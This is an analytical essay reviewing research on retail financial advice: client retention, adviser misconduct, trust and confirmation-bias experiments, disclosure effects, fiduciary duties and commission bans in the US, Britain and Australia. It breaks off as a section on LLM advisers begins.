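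Some of this would happen even if clients learned nothing. An adviser who keeps more clients, for whatever reason, manages more money, so large advisers should have lower exit rates almost by definition. People open more accounts as they have children and approach retirement. Clients with several accounts may also stay longer because their accounts are more trouble to move, which would raise the average number of accounts among the clients who remain.

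The crucial assumption is that the client's impressions are right on average, so a charlatan's clients may have a few good years but eventually notice that they are getting nothing. That assumption is reasonable for services that clients can judge, such as returning calls, explaining a pension form and turning up prepared. It is much less reasonable for a credence good, which clients can't judge even after buying it. If a charlatan is attentive and sounds competent, his client's impressions might also average 5%. After ten years she would be 70% sure that he was skilled, and more experience would only make her more confident.

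### Other reasons to stay

Previtero and Xing also point out that clients are most likely to leave in the early years, which is when they would learn the most. After ten years, about 60% of clients whose adviser was still in business remained, compared with the roughly 40% who would have remained if 8.8% had left every year.

But a falling exit rate is also what one would expect if clients simply differ in how readily they move. Suppose that nobody learns anything about their adviser. Of every 100 new clients, 30 are restless and have a 25% chance of leaving each year, while the other 70 are settled and have a 2% chance. The restless ones soon leave, and the exit rate falls. These made-up numbers come very close to the Canadian records:

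| Clients remaining after | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian records | 91% | 85% | 72% | 65% | 60% |
| Restless and settled clients, no learning | 91% | 84% | 70% | 65% | 59% |

This doesn't prove that Canadian clients learned nothing, and I chose the numbers to fit.

They are meant only to show that a curve of this shape could come from clients who have recognised a good adviser or from clients who rarely change anything.

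The same records show signs of inertia. Most clients whose adviser died, retired or resigned accepted the replacement their firm gave them, although one might expect clients who had learned to recognise skill to consider other advisers. Many funds also charged penalties for selling early, which made leaving expensive. In Britain, few clients who gave their adviser a low score ruled out using that adviser again.

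Inertia is a weaker explanation for why clients handed over more money, although automatic monthly payments would produce some of the increase. Misplaced trust would explain it better, because a client who wrongly believes that her adviser is excellent will stay, add money and open another account, just as she would if she were right.

Previtero and Xing found that advisers who gave up within two to four years had been losing 14.4% of their clients a year, about twice the rate of those who lasted more than ten. This suggests that clients do notice differences between advisers. Some of the advisers who gave up may have been disorganised or hard to reach, and their clients were probably right to leave. A client's staying is therefore some evidence that the parts of the service she can see are satisfactory, but much weaker evidence about whether she needed the product she bought or whether it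 cost too much.

### Advisers who keep working after misconduct

If clients drove bad advisers out of business, few advisers with a record of misconduct would still be working. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of US advisers had such a record, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Roughly a third of those with a record were repeat offenders.

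Employers punished misconduct, and about half of the advisers lost their jobs afterwards. But Egan and colleagues report in their 2016 draft that 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Their data cover all American advisers from 2005 to 2015. If the other half kept their jobs, about 72% of advisers were still in the business a year after misconduct. Advisers with a record were also five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct, so the firms that hired them were taking a known risk.

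These are employers' decisions, so they don't show directly that clients stayed. But a firm would have little reason to hire an adviser who could not attract or keep clients. Misconduct was concentrated in firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with less educated and older populations. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and serve customers who are unlikely to notice it, while others use a clean record to attract better-informed customers. In such a market, competition does not remove bad advisers, because they serve different clients from the good ones.

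Most advisers have no misconduct record, and many who give poor advice have broken no rule, so the study cannot show how common poor advice is. But it does undermine the idea that an adviser's survival is a sign of quality, since misconduct is easier to detect than an unnecessary fund or a badly designed plan.

### Peace of mind

Some benefits of advice need no market test because clients feel them directly. For *Peace of mind*, a report by the British research organisation ILC-UK, Himawan interviewed 32 people, some of whom had taken financial advice and some who had not. Those who had taken advice described greater confidence, more control over their finances, a better understanding of risk, and less worry than they thought they would have had otherwise. They also seemed better prepared for retirement, and said seeing an adviser had pushed them to act on plans they might have put off.

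The wealth manager St. James's Place supported the research, and its staff assisted throughout. The report recommends promoting the non-financial benefits of advice to attract more people to it, which would suit the sponsor. That is a reason for caution, but the finding that clients value peace of mind most is probably sound, because Craig's interviews for the British regulator found the same.

It is harder to tell whether advice caused the difference. People who plan ahead may be more likely both to hire an adviser and to feel prepared. Clients also can't reliably report how worried they would have been without advice. Himawan also found that people who had never taken advice expected much the same benefits from it as clients reported, apart from greater control. Clients may have got what they expected, or they may have described what they thought advice was supposed to do.

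Feeling less worried is valuable in itself, particularly for someone who used to lie awake over her pension. But the relief often depends on a belief that could be false. Some of the people interviewed were relieved to think that an expert was constantly reviewing their finances, and others that they were "doing the right thing". If the adviser reviews a client's finances only once a year, or her plan will run out of money when she is 80, she will feel just as relieved until she finds out. By then she will have had some years of comfort but lost the chance to save more or retire later.

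### Separating real benefits from felt ones

To test whether reassurance is more than a feeling, researchers could grade clients' plans, as the Australian regulator did, and ask how confident each client was that her money would last. If clients with sound plans were clearly more confident than those with poor ones, confidence would be a useful sign of a plan's quality. The Australian satisfaction ratings are discouraging, because they were high even for poor advice.

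Other benefits are visible in a client's behaviour. She may save more, pay off an expensive debt, buy insurance that her family needs, or keep her shares through a crash. To find out whether the adviser caused this, researchers could offer free advice to a random half of the people on a waiting list and compare the two halves some years later. The Canadian registration rule came close to such an experiment for share ownership, but not for debt, insurance or the amount people saved.

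Researchers could also look at moments when leaving becomes easier. If many clients left as soon as the penalty on their funds expired, they had probably been staying because of the penalty, which would weaken the case for the adviser. If few left, the reason could still be inertia or misplaced trust, so that result would not prove the advice was worth its price.

A more direct test is to give clients the information they lack. A firm could send a randomly chosen half of its clients a letter stating what they paid last year in dollars, what their portfolio earned after fees, and what a cheap benchmark fund earned. It could also offer them the same adviser with index funds, and planning at a separate price. If clients read the letter and still chose the original arrangement, that would be much better evidence that it was worth the money to them. The letter might frighten others into selling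 their shares and holding cash, so the researchers would also need to find out what those who left did with their savings.

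## How agreement wins trust: experiments and bank records

A client would weigh a letter comparing her costs and returns with a benchmark against what she already believes about her adviser. She may have formed that belief from advice she could check, such as whether to pay off a credit card, and then applied it to advice she couldn't check. *First Impressions Matter* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) tested this in an online experiment.

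### Two advisers, four questions

*Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2014), an earlier draft, describes the design in detail. Each of 1,274 Australians watched videos of two financial advisers, played by professional actors, who disagreed about four topics. On each topic, one adviser gave good advice and the other bad, and the participant then chose whose advice to follow. Most earned about A$4 for taking part, and each correct choice gave them an entry in a draw for A$50.

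Four actors played the advisers: a younger and an older man, and a younger and an older woman. They wore similar clothes, sat in similar offices and repeated each script until the wording was exact. Some appeared with the label "Certified Financial Planner", a real Australian credential. Each participant saw the same pair of advisers throughout, and the two always differed in sex, age and credential.

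The researchers needed topics with one right answer for nearly everyone. The good advisers recommended using an inheritance to pay off credit card debt, merging old pension accounts to save on fees, spreading money across many companies, and buying the cheapest of several near-identical index funds. The bad advice was wrong but sounded reasonable. On index funds, for example, the adviser said that some managers have better reputations and that "you get what you pay for".

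To find out which topics were hard, the researchers first tested the scripts on 240 other people, who saw one piece of advice at a time and said whether it was good or bad. The ranges below reflect the order in which people saw the advice. The last column comes from the main experiment, in which participants heard both sides:

| Topic | Thought good advice was bad | Thought bad advice was good | Chose the good advice after hearing both |
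|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card debt | 8–9% | 18–20% | 93% |
| Merging accounts | 6–8% | 30–31% | 90% |
| Spreading investments | 20–22% | 33–38% | 81% |
| Index fund fees | 33–34% | 38–48% | 68% |

Agnew and colleagues classed the first two topics as easy and the other two as hard. The division is clear for good advice but less so for bad advice, since almost as many people accepted bad advice about merging accounts as about spreading investments. This overlap makes the comparison between easy and hard topics less clear, though it is more likely to have hidden a difference than created one.

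The table also shows the value of a second opinion. Up to 48% of people followed bad advice about fund fees when it was the only advice they heard, but only 32% did when another adviser argued the opposite. Real clients seldom hear opposing advice, since few compare advisers before choosing one.

### Being right when the client can tell

The researchers varied the order of the topics and of the good and bad advice. Some participants had an easy topic first and last, with the hard ones in between, and others had the reverse. After the fourth choice, participants compared the two advisers on trustworthiness, competence, professionalism and several other qualities, and could rate the two as equal.

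Participants could tell good advice from bad on the two easy topics, one of which came first, but not on the two hard ones. They were about as likely to give high ratings for trustworthiness, competence and professionalism to an adviser who was right only on the easy topics as to one who was right on all four. An adviser who was right only on the hard topics did worse on trustworthiness than everyone except advisers who were always wrong.

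This comparison does not isolate the effect of the first impression, because the more trusted adviser also finished with good advice on an easy topic. Other orders of advice provide better evidence. Participants rated advisers who began with recognisably bad advice lower than those who began with recognisably good advice, even when the advice was otherwise similar. *First Impressions Matter* also reports that people follow advisers more often when the good advice comes before the bad.

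These are differences in average ratings, so we cannot tell from them what share of people would stay loyal to an adviser whose advice got worse. *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2013), a set of slides with the same title as the later draft, gives preliminary estimates from repeated choices. They suggest that loyalty had a small effect compared with the advice itself. Participants were 4 percentage points more likely to choose an adviser on the second topic if they had chosen the same one on the previous topic. This effect grew to 6 points on the third topic and 9 on the fourth. Bad advice made participants 63 to 72 points less likely to choose an adviser.

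A relationship of several years might produce more loyalty than four short videos, and real clients have more at stake than a ticket in an A$50 draw. The Boston audit offers some evidence from real meetings. Agnew and colleagues note that a large majority of the visitors surveyed said they would use the advisers they had met, although they knew that the advice had often been biased. Bateman told UNSW BusinessThink that the experiment showed that manipulation of this kind "is possible, but not that it specifically happens".

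Credentials also affected the choice. On the first topic, participants were 4.5 points less likely to choose an adviser without a credential, even though the credential had nothing to do with the quality of the advice. In practice, a credential could be a useful guide if only good advisers could earn it. But when the researchers showed people a list of real and invented credentials, the invented "Master Financial Planner" came second, well ahead of every real one except Certified Financial Planner.

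### How unclear advice can strengthen a good opinion

To explain these results, Agnew and colleagues use a model by the economists Fryer, Harms and Jackson. A client starts with some estimate of the chance that her adviser is good, and revises it after each piece of advice. Let s be the chance that a good adviser gives advice she recognises as right, and 1 − s the chance that a bad adviser does. After such advice,

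new odds = old odds × s / (1 − s).

Advice she recognises as wrong divides the odds that the adviser is good by the same factor. If s is 0.75, each clear success triples those odds, and each clear failure cuts them to a third.

A client who cannot tell whether advice is right should leave her estimate of the adviser unchanged. In the model, however, a client with limited memory has to form an opinion after each piece of advice, so she counts unclear advice as good if she already thinks well of the adviser and as bad if she does not. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.

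The difference adds up quickly. The table follows the adviser who is wrong only on the hard topics, starting from a 50% chance that he is good:

| Advice | Client who can judge all of it | Client who ignores what she can't judge | Client with confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt (good) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Spreading investments (bad) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Index fund fees (bad) | 25% | 75% | 96% |
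| Merging accounts (good) | 50% | 90% | 99% |

The client with confirmation bias ends up exactly as confident as if she had understood four good recommendations. The bad advice makes her trust the adviser more. If the adviser instead starts by being wrong about debt, her estimate falls to 25%, and the same bias then lowers it to 4% after two good but unclear recommendations.

A client who understands nothing can become just as certain. If she starts out 60% confident in the adviser, perhaps because a friend referred her, four unclear recommendations take her to 99%. Another client who starts at 40% and hears the same advice ends up below 1%, though neither has learned anything about the adviser.

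In a follow-up experiment, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018, *Learning and Confirmation Bias*) found that almost two-thirds of participants made choices consistent with treating unclear advice as good when it came from the adviser they preferred. The preferred adviser might have been good, so this does not mean that two-thirds trusted a bad one. Some people may also have chosen the same adviser again simply because they liked him. But the finding suggests that confirmation bias is common among clients.

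Agreement wins a client's trust equally well when her opinions on easy topics are wrong, because she can only compare the advice with what she already believes. If she is convinced that last year's best fund will do best again, she would count honest advice to the contrary against the adviser. An adviser who caters to her belief avoids an argument and also seems more competent, so she will be more willing to accept the next recommendation. This need not be deliberate, since an adviser who sincerely shares her mistaken beliefs will win her trust in the same way.

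### What a German bank's advisers did with clients' ideas

Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Client Involvement in Expert Advice*, studied advisers who, unlike actors in a video, could respond to what a client wanted. Since 2010, German law had required advisers to keep written minutes of their meetings with clients, including the products discussed and the reasons for each recommendation. The researchers obtained minutes of 16,933 meetings at a large branch bank between 2010 and 2013, covering 6,204 clients and 429 advisers, and linked them to the clients' accounts.

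The bank had a standard menu of actively managed funds, about half of them its own, and no index funds. Advisers could depart from the menu if a client asked. They earned a fixed wage plus variable monthly pay of at most 10% of salary. The variable pay typically depended on team or branch results, new client money and client satisfaction surveys, so advisers had a small financial reason to please clients as well as to sell.

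The researchers searched the minutes for requests, and two people checked the results by hand. Only requests for a specific investment counted. One client wanted to put €18,000 into a Jamaican bond, and another wanted an investment because his son owned it. In all, 472 clients, or 8%, brought at least one idea of their own. These clients were more often men, had larger portfolios and were more willing to take risks than the other clients.

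Advisers were 12 percentage points less likely to recommend a standard product to these clients than to others. The difference was still 7 points after the researchers adjusted for risk tolerance, existing investments and the individual adviser, among other factors. When a recommendation came from a client's idea, it was more likely to be a single company's shares, especially if the client already held a lot of them and so had the most need to diversify.

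Hackethal and colleagues compared the results with those of passive clients, adjusting for risk tolerance and other traits:

| | Clients with ideas, compared with others | Average client |
|---|---|---|
| Net return | 0.1 points a year lower (not significant) | 2% |
| Volatility | 0.5 points a year higher | 6% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.06 lower | 0.45 |
| Alpha | 0.9 points a year lower | – |
| Willingness to recommend the bank, from 0 to 10 | 0.07 lower (not significant) | – |

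Clients with ideas earned about the same as the others but took more risk, so their Sharpe ratio and alpha were lower. A client would have trouble noticing this because her return looked normal.

The passive clients did not get low fees either, since the bank's own all-in-one funds charged an average of 2.28% a year. Hackethal and colleagues found no sign that clients with ideas were trying to avoid such fees. Excluding the bank's own funds, the funds these clients asked for were slightly more expensive than those offered to other clients.

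### How much the advisers were to blame

The researchers compare these advisers to doctors who prescribe antibiotics because a patient insists. The comparison fits some cases, but the minutes also record advisers who objected. One wrote that a client wanted to put all her available money into a single fund against the adviser's recommendation. Another told a client who asked about a car company's shares that a fund would be safer. The word "recommendation" in the minutes therefore covers anything from enthusiastic agreement to reluctant consent. Advisers may also have had a reason to attribute risky purchases to clients, since the minutes could protect the bank in a later dispute.

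Clients with ideas of their own also made about a third of their purchases without consulting an adviser, compared with about a fifth for other clients, so their portfolios might have been poorly diversified whatever the adviser said. The study shows that advisers accommodated these clients, but not how much better the portfolios would have been if the advisers had refused. Some clients would probably have bought the shares anyway or moved to another bank.

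The records do not fit one version of the catering story, in which advisers agree with a new client to win her trust and sell her expensive funds later. Advisers were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend a standard product when they had just taken over a client from a colleague, and they did not defer noticeably more to the client's ideas at these meetings than at others. They seem to have given way under pressure from clients rather than according to a plan. But these clients had been with the bank for 20 years on average, so an adviser trying to win customers for a new business might behave differently.

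### What the satisfaction survey could have missed

Each month the bank asked a random group of 30,000 recent customers whether they would recommend it to friends or colleagues. According to the study's text, 1,618 of the clients in the sample took part, but its results table lists 1,683 observations. If clients with ideas were as likely to take part as the rest, only about 125 of them did.

The estimated difference of 0.07 points has a standard error of 0.197, so the true difference could plausibly lie between 0.46 points lower and 0.32 points higher. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 0.55 points on the 11-point scale.

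The survey could easily have missed a gap as large as 0.48 points, which is how much lower the clients most willing to take risk scored the bank than the least willing did. The result rules out a large difference in client satisfaction between the two groups, but not a moderate one. The question was also about the bank, so some customers may have been thinking of its branches or website.

Unlike the satisfaction surveys from Britain, Australia and the United States, this one was matched to clients' accounts, so Hackethal and colleagues could test directly whether satisfaction follows returns. An extra 10 percentage points of return in the previous year went with a satisfaction score about half a point higher, but the standard error was 0.9, so there may have been no relationship or quite a strong one. Everything they measured, including returns, risk tolerance, age and the client's own ideas,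 explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

### Good advice that few people wanted

If clients trust advisers who agree with them, few may listen to unbiased advice. Bhattacharya, Hackethal, Kaesler, Loos and Meyer tested this in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012) by arranging for a German brokerage to offer free, computer-generated advice to a random sample of about 8,000 customers. As Agnew and colleagues summarise it, only 5%, about 400 people, used the advice, and fewer still acted on it. Those who followed it ended up with more efficient portfolios, meaning a better return for the risk they took.

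At the German branch bank, by contrast, clients carried out about 75% of their advisers' recommendations within 30 days. But the brokerage's customers had chosen to invest for themselves, and many may not have wanted advice from anyone. The bank's minutes also recorded what the adviser and client had agreed on by the end of a meeting, so a high rate of acceptance is not surprising. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people prefer expensive advice from a person to good advice from a computer.

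Other research suggests that disagreement does matter. Hackethal and colleagues cite experiments showing that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. They also cite a study by Borgsen, Glaser and Weber of a consumer protection centre, where clients followed about half of the advice. Clients who came to confirm an idea of their own were less likely to follow the advice. An unbiased adviser will sometimes have to disappoint such people, even if the advice is free.

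### Why disclosure can backfire

Experiments suggest that telling a client about her adviser's conflict of interest may not protect her, even though she can then, in principle, treat the recommendation with suspicion.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. When participants learned that an adviser gained from high estimates, they discounted the advice, but not enough. Advisers who knew the conflict had been disclosed also exaggerated more. Participants made larger errors with disclosure than without it.

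Suppose, for example, that a jar holds $15. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $20 and the client takes off $2 to be safe, so her estimate is $3 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the client, now more suspicious, takes off $4. Her estimate is now $5 too high, even though she discounted the advice by twice as much.

Advisers might exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice. They may also feel that once they have warned the client, she is responsible for what happens next. The second motive is more worrying for financial advice because it could affect advisers who would otherwise hold back out of conscience.

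In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. Turning down a recommendation after hearing about the conflict can look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty or refusing to help him earn a living. A client may therefore buy a product she has doubts about to avoid an awkward moment, in which case her purchase is not evidence of trust.

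The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. Disclosure can also improve the advice. In later experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. Many retail advisers can't make that choice, because their firm decides how to pay them.

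These experiments mostly involved strangers and small sums, so the effects may be quite different in size between a client and an adviser she has known for ten years. The social pressure could well be greater, since the client has a relationship to protect. But a bank could reduce it cheaply by mailing her the fees and commissions before the meeting and giving her a week afterwards to cancel without speaking to her adviser.

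## Commission bans and stricter duties as tests of the adviser's incentives

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest to clients leaves the conflict in place. Governments can go further by imposing stricter duties on advisers or banning commissions. These changes also work as natural experiments, because the law often changes for some advisers and not others. If incentives shape advice that clients can't judge, the advice should change when the law does, even if clients don't notice the difference.

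### A duty that depends on the state

A deferred annuity is an insurance contract that a saver pays into now and can draw an income from in retirement. Some Americans who sell annuities are licensed only as brokers, and others are also registered as investment advisers. Federal law makes the registered advisers fiduciaries in every state, but those licensed only as brokers are fiduciaries only in states whose courts have ruled that brokers are.

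Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used these differences to test the duty's effects. They used 2013 to 2015 sales records from one of the five largest annuity companies to study 22,472 contracts sold in counties along the borders between states with different rulings. People on either side of such a border are much alike. To account for remaining differences between states, the researchers used dually registered advisers, whose duty is the same on both sides, as a comparison group.

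They calculated each contract's expected return after fees, adjusted for risk, from its terms and the past behaviour of the funds it offered. This is a measure of advice quality, since it doesn't depend on how the investment turned out. The table shows the results in percentage points a year, compared with dually registered advisers in states where brokers have no fiduciary duty:

| | Brokers have no fiduciary duty | Brokers have a fiduciary duty |
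|---|---|---|
| Contracts sold by brokers | +0.19 | +0.39 |
| Contracts sold by dually registered advisers | 0 | −0.06 |

Brokers' contracts were 0.20 percentage points better where the duty applied, while other advisers' contracts were slightly worse. The estimated effect of the duty is the difference between these two figures, 0.25 points after rounding, or about 9% of the average return of 2.8%. The standard error is 0.11, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a point.

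The border matters because brokers and advisers may work for firms with different business models and attract different clients. In the left-hand column, brokers without a fiduciary duty sold slightly better contracts than advisers who had one, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have suggested that the duty does harm.

The company offered the same annuities on both sides of a border, so the gain came from what brokers chose to sell. Where the duty applied, they sold fewer variable annuities and more fixed indexed annuities. The value of a variable annuity depends on investment funds that the client picks, while a fixed indexed annuity can follow a share index up to a limit and protect the client from losses. The variable annuities they sold offered more funds, and better-rated ones.

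The 0.25 points come to $200 a year on the median broker's contract of about $80,000. A client would need 1,600 years of returns to notice that amount, by the formula used earlier for a cost of 1.5 points. Surveys cited by Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that most clients don't know which kind of adviser they have. Client satisfaction was probably much the same on both sides of the border, although the study did not measure it.

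### Better advice or fewer firms

Counties where the duty applied had 16% fewer broker firms, a loss of roughly half a firm in the average county, which had about three. The duty may therefore have improved the average quality of advice only by closing the firms that gave the worst advice.

Suppose four firms recommend annuities with expected returns of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. If a stricter duty only adds legal and compliance costs, some firms may close, but the others will recommend what they did before, and no client will be offered an expected return of 4.5%. If annuities with that return start to sell, the duty must have changed what firms recommend or made room for better firms. Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence of this kind. They estimate that higher costs caused most of the closures but did not much change the mix of good and bad firms. Most of the improvement therefore seems to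 have come from different advice.

Their simulations suggest that a stricter duty would improve advice further and lead more firms to close. These results are less certain than the border comparison because they depend on a model. The model assumes that clients don't choose firms by the quality of the advice, which is reasonable for a credence good.

The number of clients does not necessarily fall when the number of firms does. In a January 2020 draft, Bhattacharya and colleagues reported that the duty did not reduce the amount of annuities sold, but the abstract of the published version no longer mentions this. The data also come from only one company, so it is hard to know whether clients who bought nothing from it went elsewhere or gave up on advice.

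### What a proposed rule did to sales

The border study tested a duty while leaving commission in place. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examines how strongly commission affects sales. It found that insurers typically paid brokers more for selling more expensive variable annuities, and that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

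In 2016 the US Department of Labor moved to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, so firms' preparations for it must have produced much of its effect. The size of the fall makes it unlikely that clients had been asking for expensive annuities all along. But because the rule was national, there was no unaffected state to compare with, and other changes in the market may have contributed. The fall in sales also does not show what clients did instead. Some may have bought a cheaper annuity, while others may not have bought one at all.

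### Complaints after a change of regulator

Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, studied a change in enforcement that left advisers' pay, their fiduciary duty and the other rules the same. In January 2012, US firms managing between $25 million and $100 million moved from SEC to state supervision. Complaints against these firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year, or 30 to 40% of the usual rate, relative to those against firms that stayed under the SEC. The complaints also cited breaches of fiduciary duty more often.

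More complaints could mean worse service, more watchful clients, or a new regulator that encouraged people to come forward. In *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, Reuter (2018) made a similar point about an earlier draft, noting that a change of regulator can affect both how much misconduct is detected and how many innocent advisers are suspected.

Charoenwong and colleagues found that complaints rose most in the states whose regulators had the fewest resources, and against firms far from the regulator's office. This is good evidence against the idea that better regulators were drawing out complaints. Complaints also rose most against firms with less sophisticated clients, who are unlikely to have heard about the new supervisor and started watching their adviser more closely. The researchers are more cautious about the size of the effect, because the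 SEC had fewer firms to supervise after the change and may have supervised the rest better.

Complaints, which they regard as a measure of customer satisfaction, capture at most the extreme end of it. The usual rate was about 1% a year, so an increase of about a third would hardly show up in a satisfaction survey. Complaints help detect changes in conduct that some clients can recognise, such as unauthorised trades or invented investments. They miss faults that clients can't recognise, so the advice may have got worse by more than the complaints suggest.

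### The British commission ban

Britain stopped fund companies from paying commission to advisers at the end of 2012. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) notes that the same reform raised the qualifications advisers needed and changed what they had to disclose, so the changes that followed can't all be attributed to the ban.

Europe Economics, a consultancy, wrote the main early evaluation, the *Retail Distribution Review Post Implementation Review* (2014), for the regulator. It found that sales of products that had paid high commission fell and sales of products that had paid little or none rose, with an abrupt shift around the date of the ban. This is the best British evidence that commission had been shaping recommendations.

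The effect on cost is less clear. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commission, but advisers charged more for advice. If a fund's fee falls from 1.5% to 0.75% and the adviser starts charging 0.75%, the client pays the same as before. Europe Economics could not tell whether clients' total costs had risen or fallen.

The evidence on advice quality is also indirect. The German consumer organisation vzbv (2017) quotes the British regulator and Treasury as seeing "major improvements to the quality of financial advice", but the regulator had introduced the reform they were judging. Europe Economics inferred that quality had probably improved because advisers were better qualified and less biased between products. Independent experts' grades for advice given before and after the ban would be stronger evidence.

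The ban also left some incentives in place. Most firms chose to charge only if the client went ahead with a recommendation, so an adviser still earned nothing for telling a client to leave her money where it was. Percentage fees gave advisers a reason to sign clients up for continuing service, and according to King's trade press report, *FCA warns of 'significant price clustering'* (2020), 90% were given ongoing advice. Yet in the research for the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020), most people who wanted help with a complex decision wanted it only once. Not all of those people were clients, though, and someone with a large pension may need more than one meeting.

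The FCA checked whether 22 of the largest advice firms were carrying out the annual reviews their clients paid for. It reported in February 2025 that the firms had carried out about 83% of the reviews that were due. In another 15% of cases the client declined or did not reply, and in fewer than 2% the firm had made no attempt. Charging for reviews they never tried to carry out therefore seems rare at these firms. The figures do not show whether the clients needed a review each year or whether it was worth the fee.

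No published survey seems to have measured British clients' satisfaction with the same question before and after the ban. The FCA reports that satisfaction with advice rose from 48% in 2017 to 56% in 2020, but the ban was already in force by 2017. Its later survey, described earlier, found that satisfaction with advisers had fallen again by 2024, with the ban still in force. Europe Economics found no increase in trust two years after the reform. Investment Week reports that the regulator admitted some people decided advice was not good value once they saw its true cost. They had presumably been content to pay a similar amount when it was hidden in a fund's charges.

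### Australia's reforms

Australia banned commission on most new investment products from July 2013 and required advisers to act in their clients' best interests. Commission on older arrangements continued until 2021, and commission on life insurance was capped rather than banned.

In 2018 ASIC published a review of the four largest banks and the wealth manager AMP, all of which both made financial products and ran advice businesses. In-house products made up 21% of the firms' approved lists but received 68% of clients' money. Of the files ASIC examined in which advisers had moved clients into in-house products, 75% did not show that the adviser had met the best-interests duty, and 10% contained advice likely to leave the client significantly worse off.

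ASIC picked a risky type of advice, so 75% is not an estimate for all Australian advisers. Some advisers may also have given sound advice but kept poor records, so the 10% is the better measure of harm. Even so, advisers clearly still preferred in-house products after commission ended, because their employers still profited from selling them. Weak enforcement may also have contributed, since the American complaints suggest that supervision affects how well advisers follow their duty.

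The number of Australian advisers later fell from about 28,000 at the end of 2018 to fewer than 16,000 in 2023. Most of this decline came long after the commission ban and followed tougher education requirements, a public inquiry into financial misconduct and the banks' withdrawal from advice. It is therefore better evidence of the combined effect of reform than of the effect of banning commission.

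### The rules in 2026

The three largest Western markets have adopted different rules. In the United States, brokers are still subject to Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to act in a customer's best interest but lets them earn commission. In 2024 the Department of Labor tried again to make more retirement advisers fiduciaries, but federal courts in Texas blocked the rule before it took effect.

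Britain has kept its commission ban. To reach people who don't pay for full advice, the FCA designed a service called targeted support, due to start in April 2026. Under it, a firm can suggest a course of action suited to a group of similar customers without analysing each one's finances.

BETTER FINANCE (2022), which represents investors, reports that the Netherlands has banned commission since 2014, while most other EU countries allow both commission and fees. Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils its retail investment strategy* reported in May 2023 that the Commission would wait three years before considering a full ban. The European Commission proposed banning commission only on sales made without advice, and Funds Europe reports that fund industry bodies objected even to that. The European Parliament and national governments dropped the partial ban in 2024, and the deal they reached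 in December 2025 left commission on advised sales legal.

### Whether small savers lose their advisers

The main argument against these reforms is that they leave people with modest savings without advice. Europe Economics divided Britons who might need advice but don't get it into three groups: those who aren't interested in investing, those unwilling to pay the full price, and those whom firms turn away. The ban probably made more people unwilling to pay by making the price visible. It may also have led firms to turn more people away, as some concentrated on richer clients, but Europe Economics thought few clients were affected and that other firms had probably taken most of them on. Banks, which had been good at persuading uninterested customers to invest, also cut back their advice, though not only because of the ban.

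Later figures show modest growth rather than a collapse. MoneyAge's *FCA publishes evaluation of work on financial advice market* (2020) reports that the number of advisers rose from 35,000 in 2012 to 36,400 in 2019, and that the share of adults who had recently received advice rose from 6% in 2017 to 8%. These comparisons make the reform look better because some advisers had already left before it took effect. By 2020 the average client had more than £150,000 under advice. The FCA also found that 8.4 million adults with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal support in the past year, and that 37% of people with that much money held it all in cash. Many of them would have done so under commission too. The most common reason people gave for not seeking full advice was that they didn't think they needed it.

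How much lost access would outweigh the better advice? The earlier estimate from Canada was that a first adviser left a cautious household about 0.9 percentage points a year better off, even at high fees. Suppose that a reform raises the returns of everyone who keeps an adviser by 0.25 points, as the fiduciary duty did for annuities, and costs everyone who loses one 0.9 points. If they all have equal savings, the reform does more harm than good when the share who lose their adviser, p, is large enough that

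0.9 × p > 0.25 × (1 − p),

which is true above about 22%. If the reform instead saves each remaining client a full point, the threshold is about 53%. Small savers have less money, so the loss in dollars would be lower than this suggests, although each dollar probably matters more to them.

The American duty reduced the number of broker firms by 16% and the number of all firms by about 9%, though the second estimate is not clearly different from zero. If clients mostly moved to the remaining firms, the loss of access was well below 22%. On this evidence, a stricter duty probably does more good than harm. The evidence that it improves advice is fairly strong, though it covers only one product in one country. The case for a commission ban is weaker. Britain's ban changed what advisers recommended and doesn't seem to have caused large numbers of clients to leave, but nobody has shown that clients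 now pay less in total.

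## AI financial advisers: what users think of the advice and how good it is

Savers who can't find or afford an adviser can now ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Studies of LLM advisers help to separate the adviser's pay from the client's difficulty in judging advice, two problems that usually occur together with human advisers. The models in these studies earned no commission, so if users still can't tell good advice from bad, the adviser's pay is not the reason.

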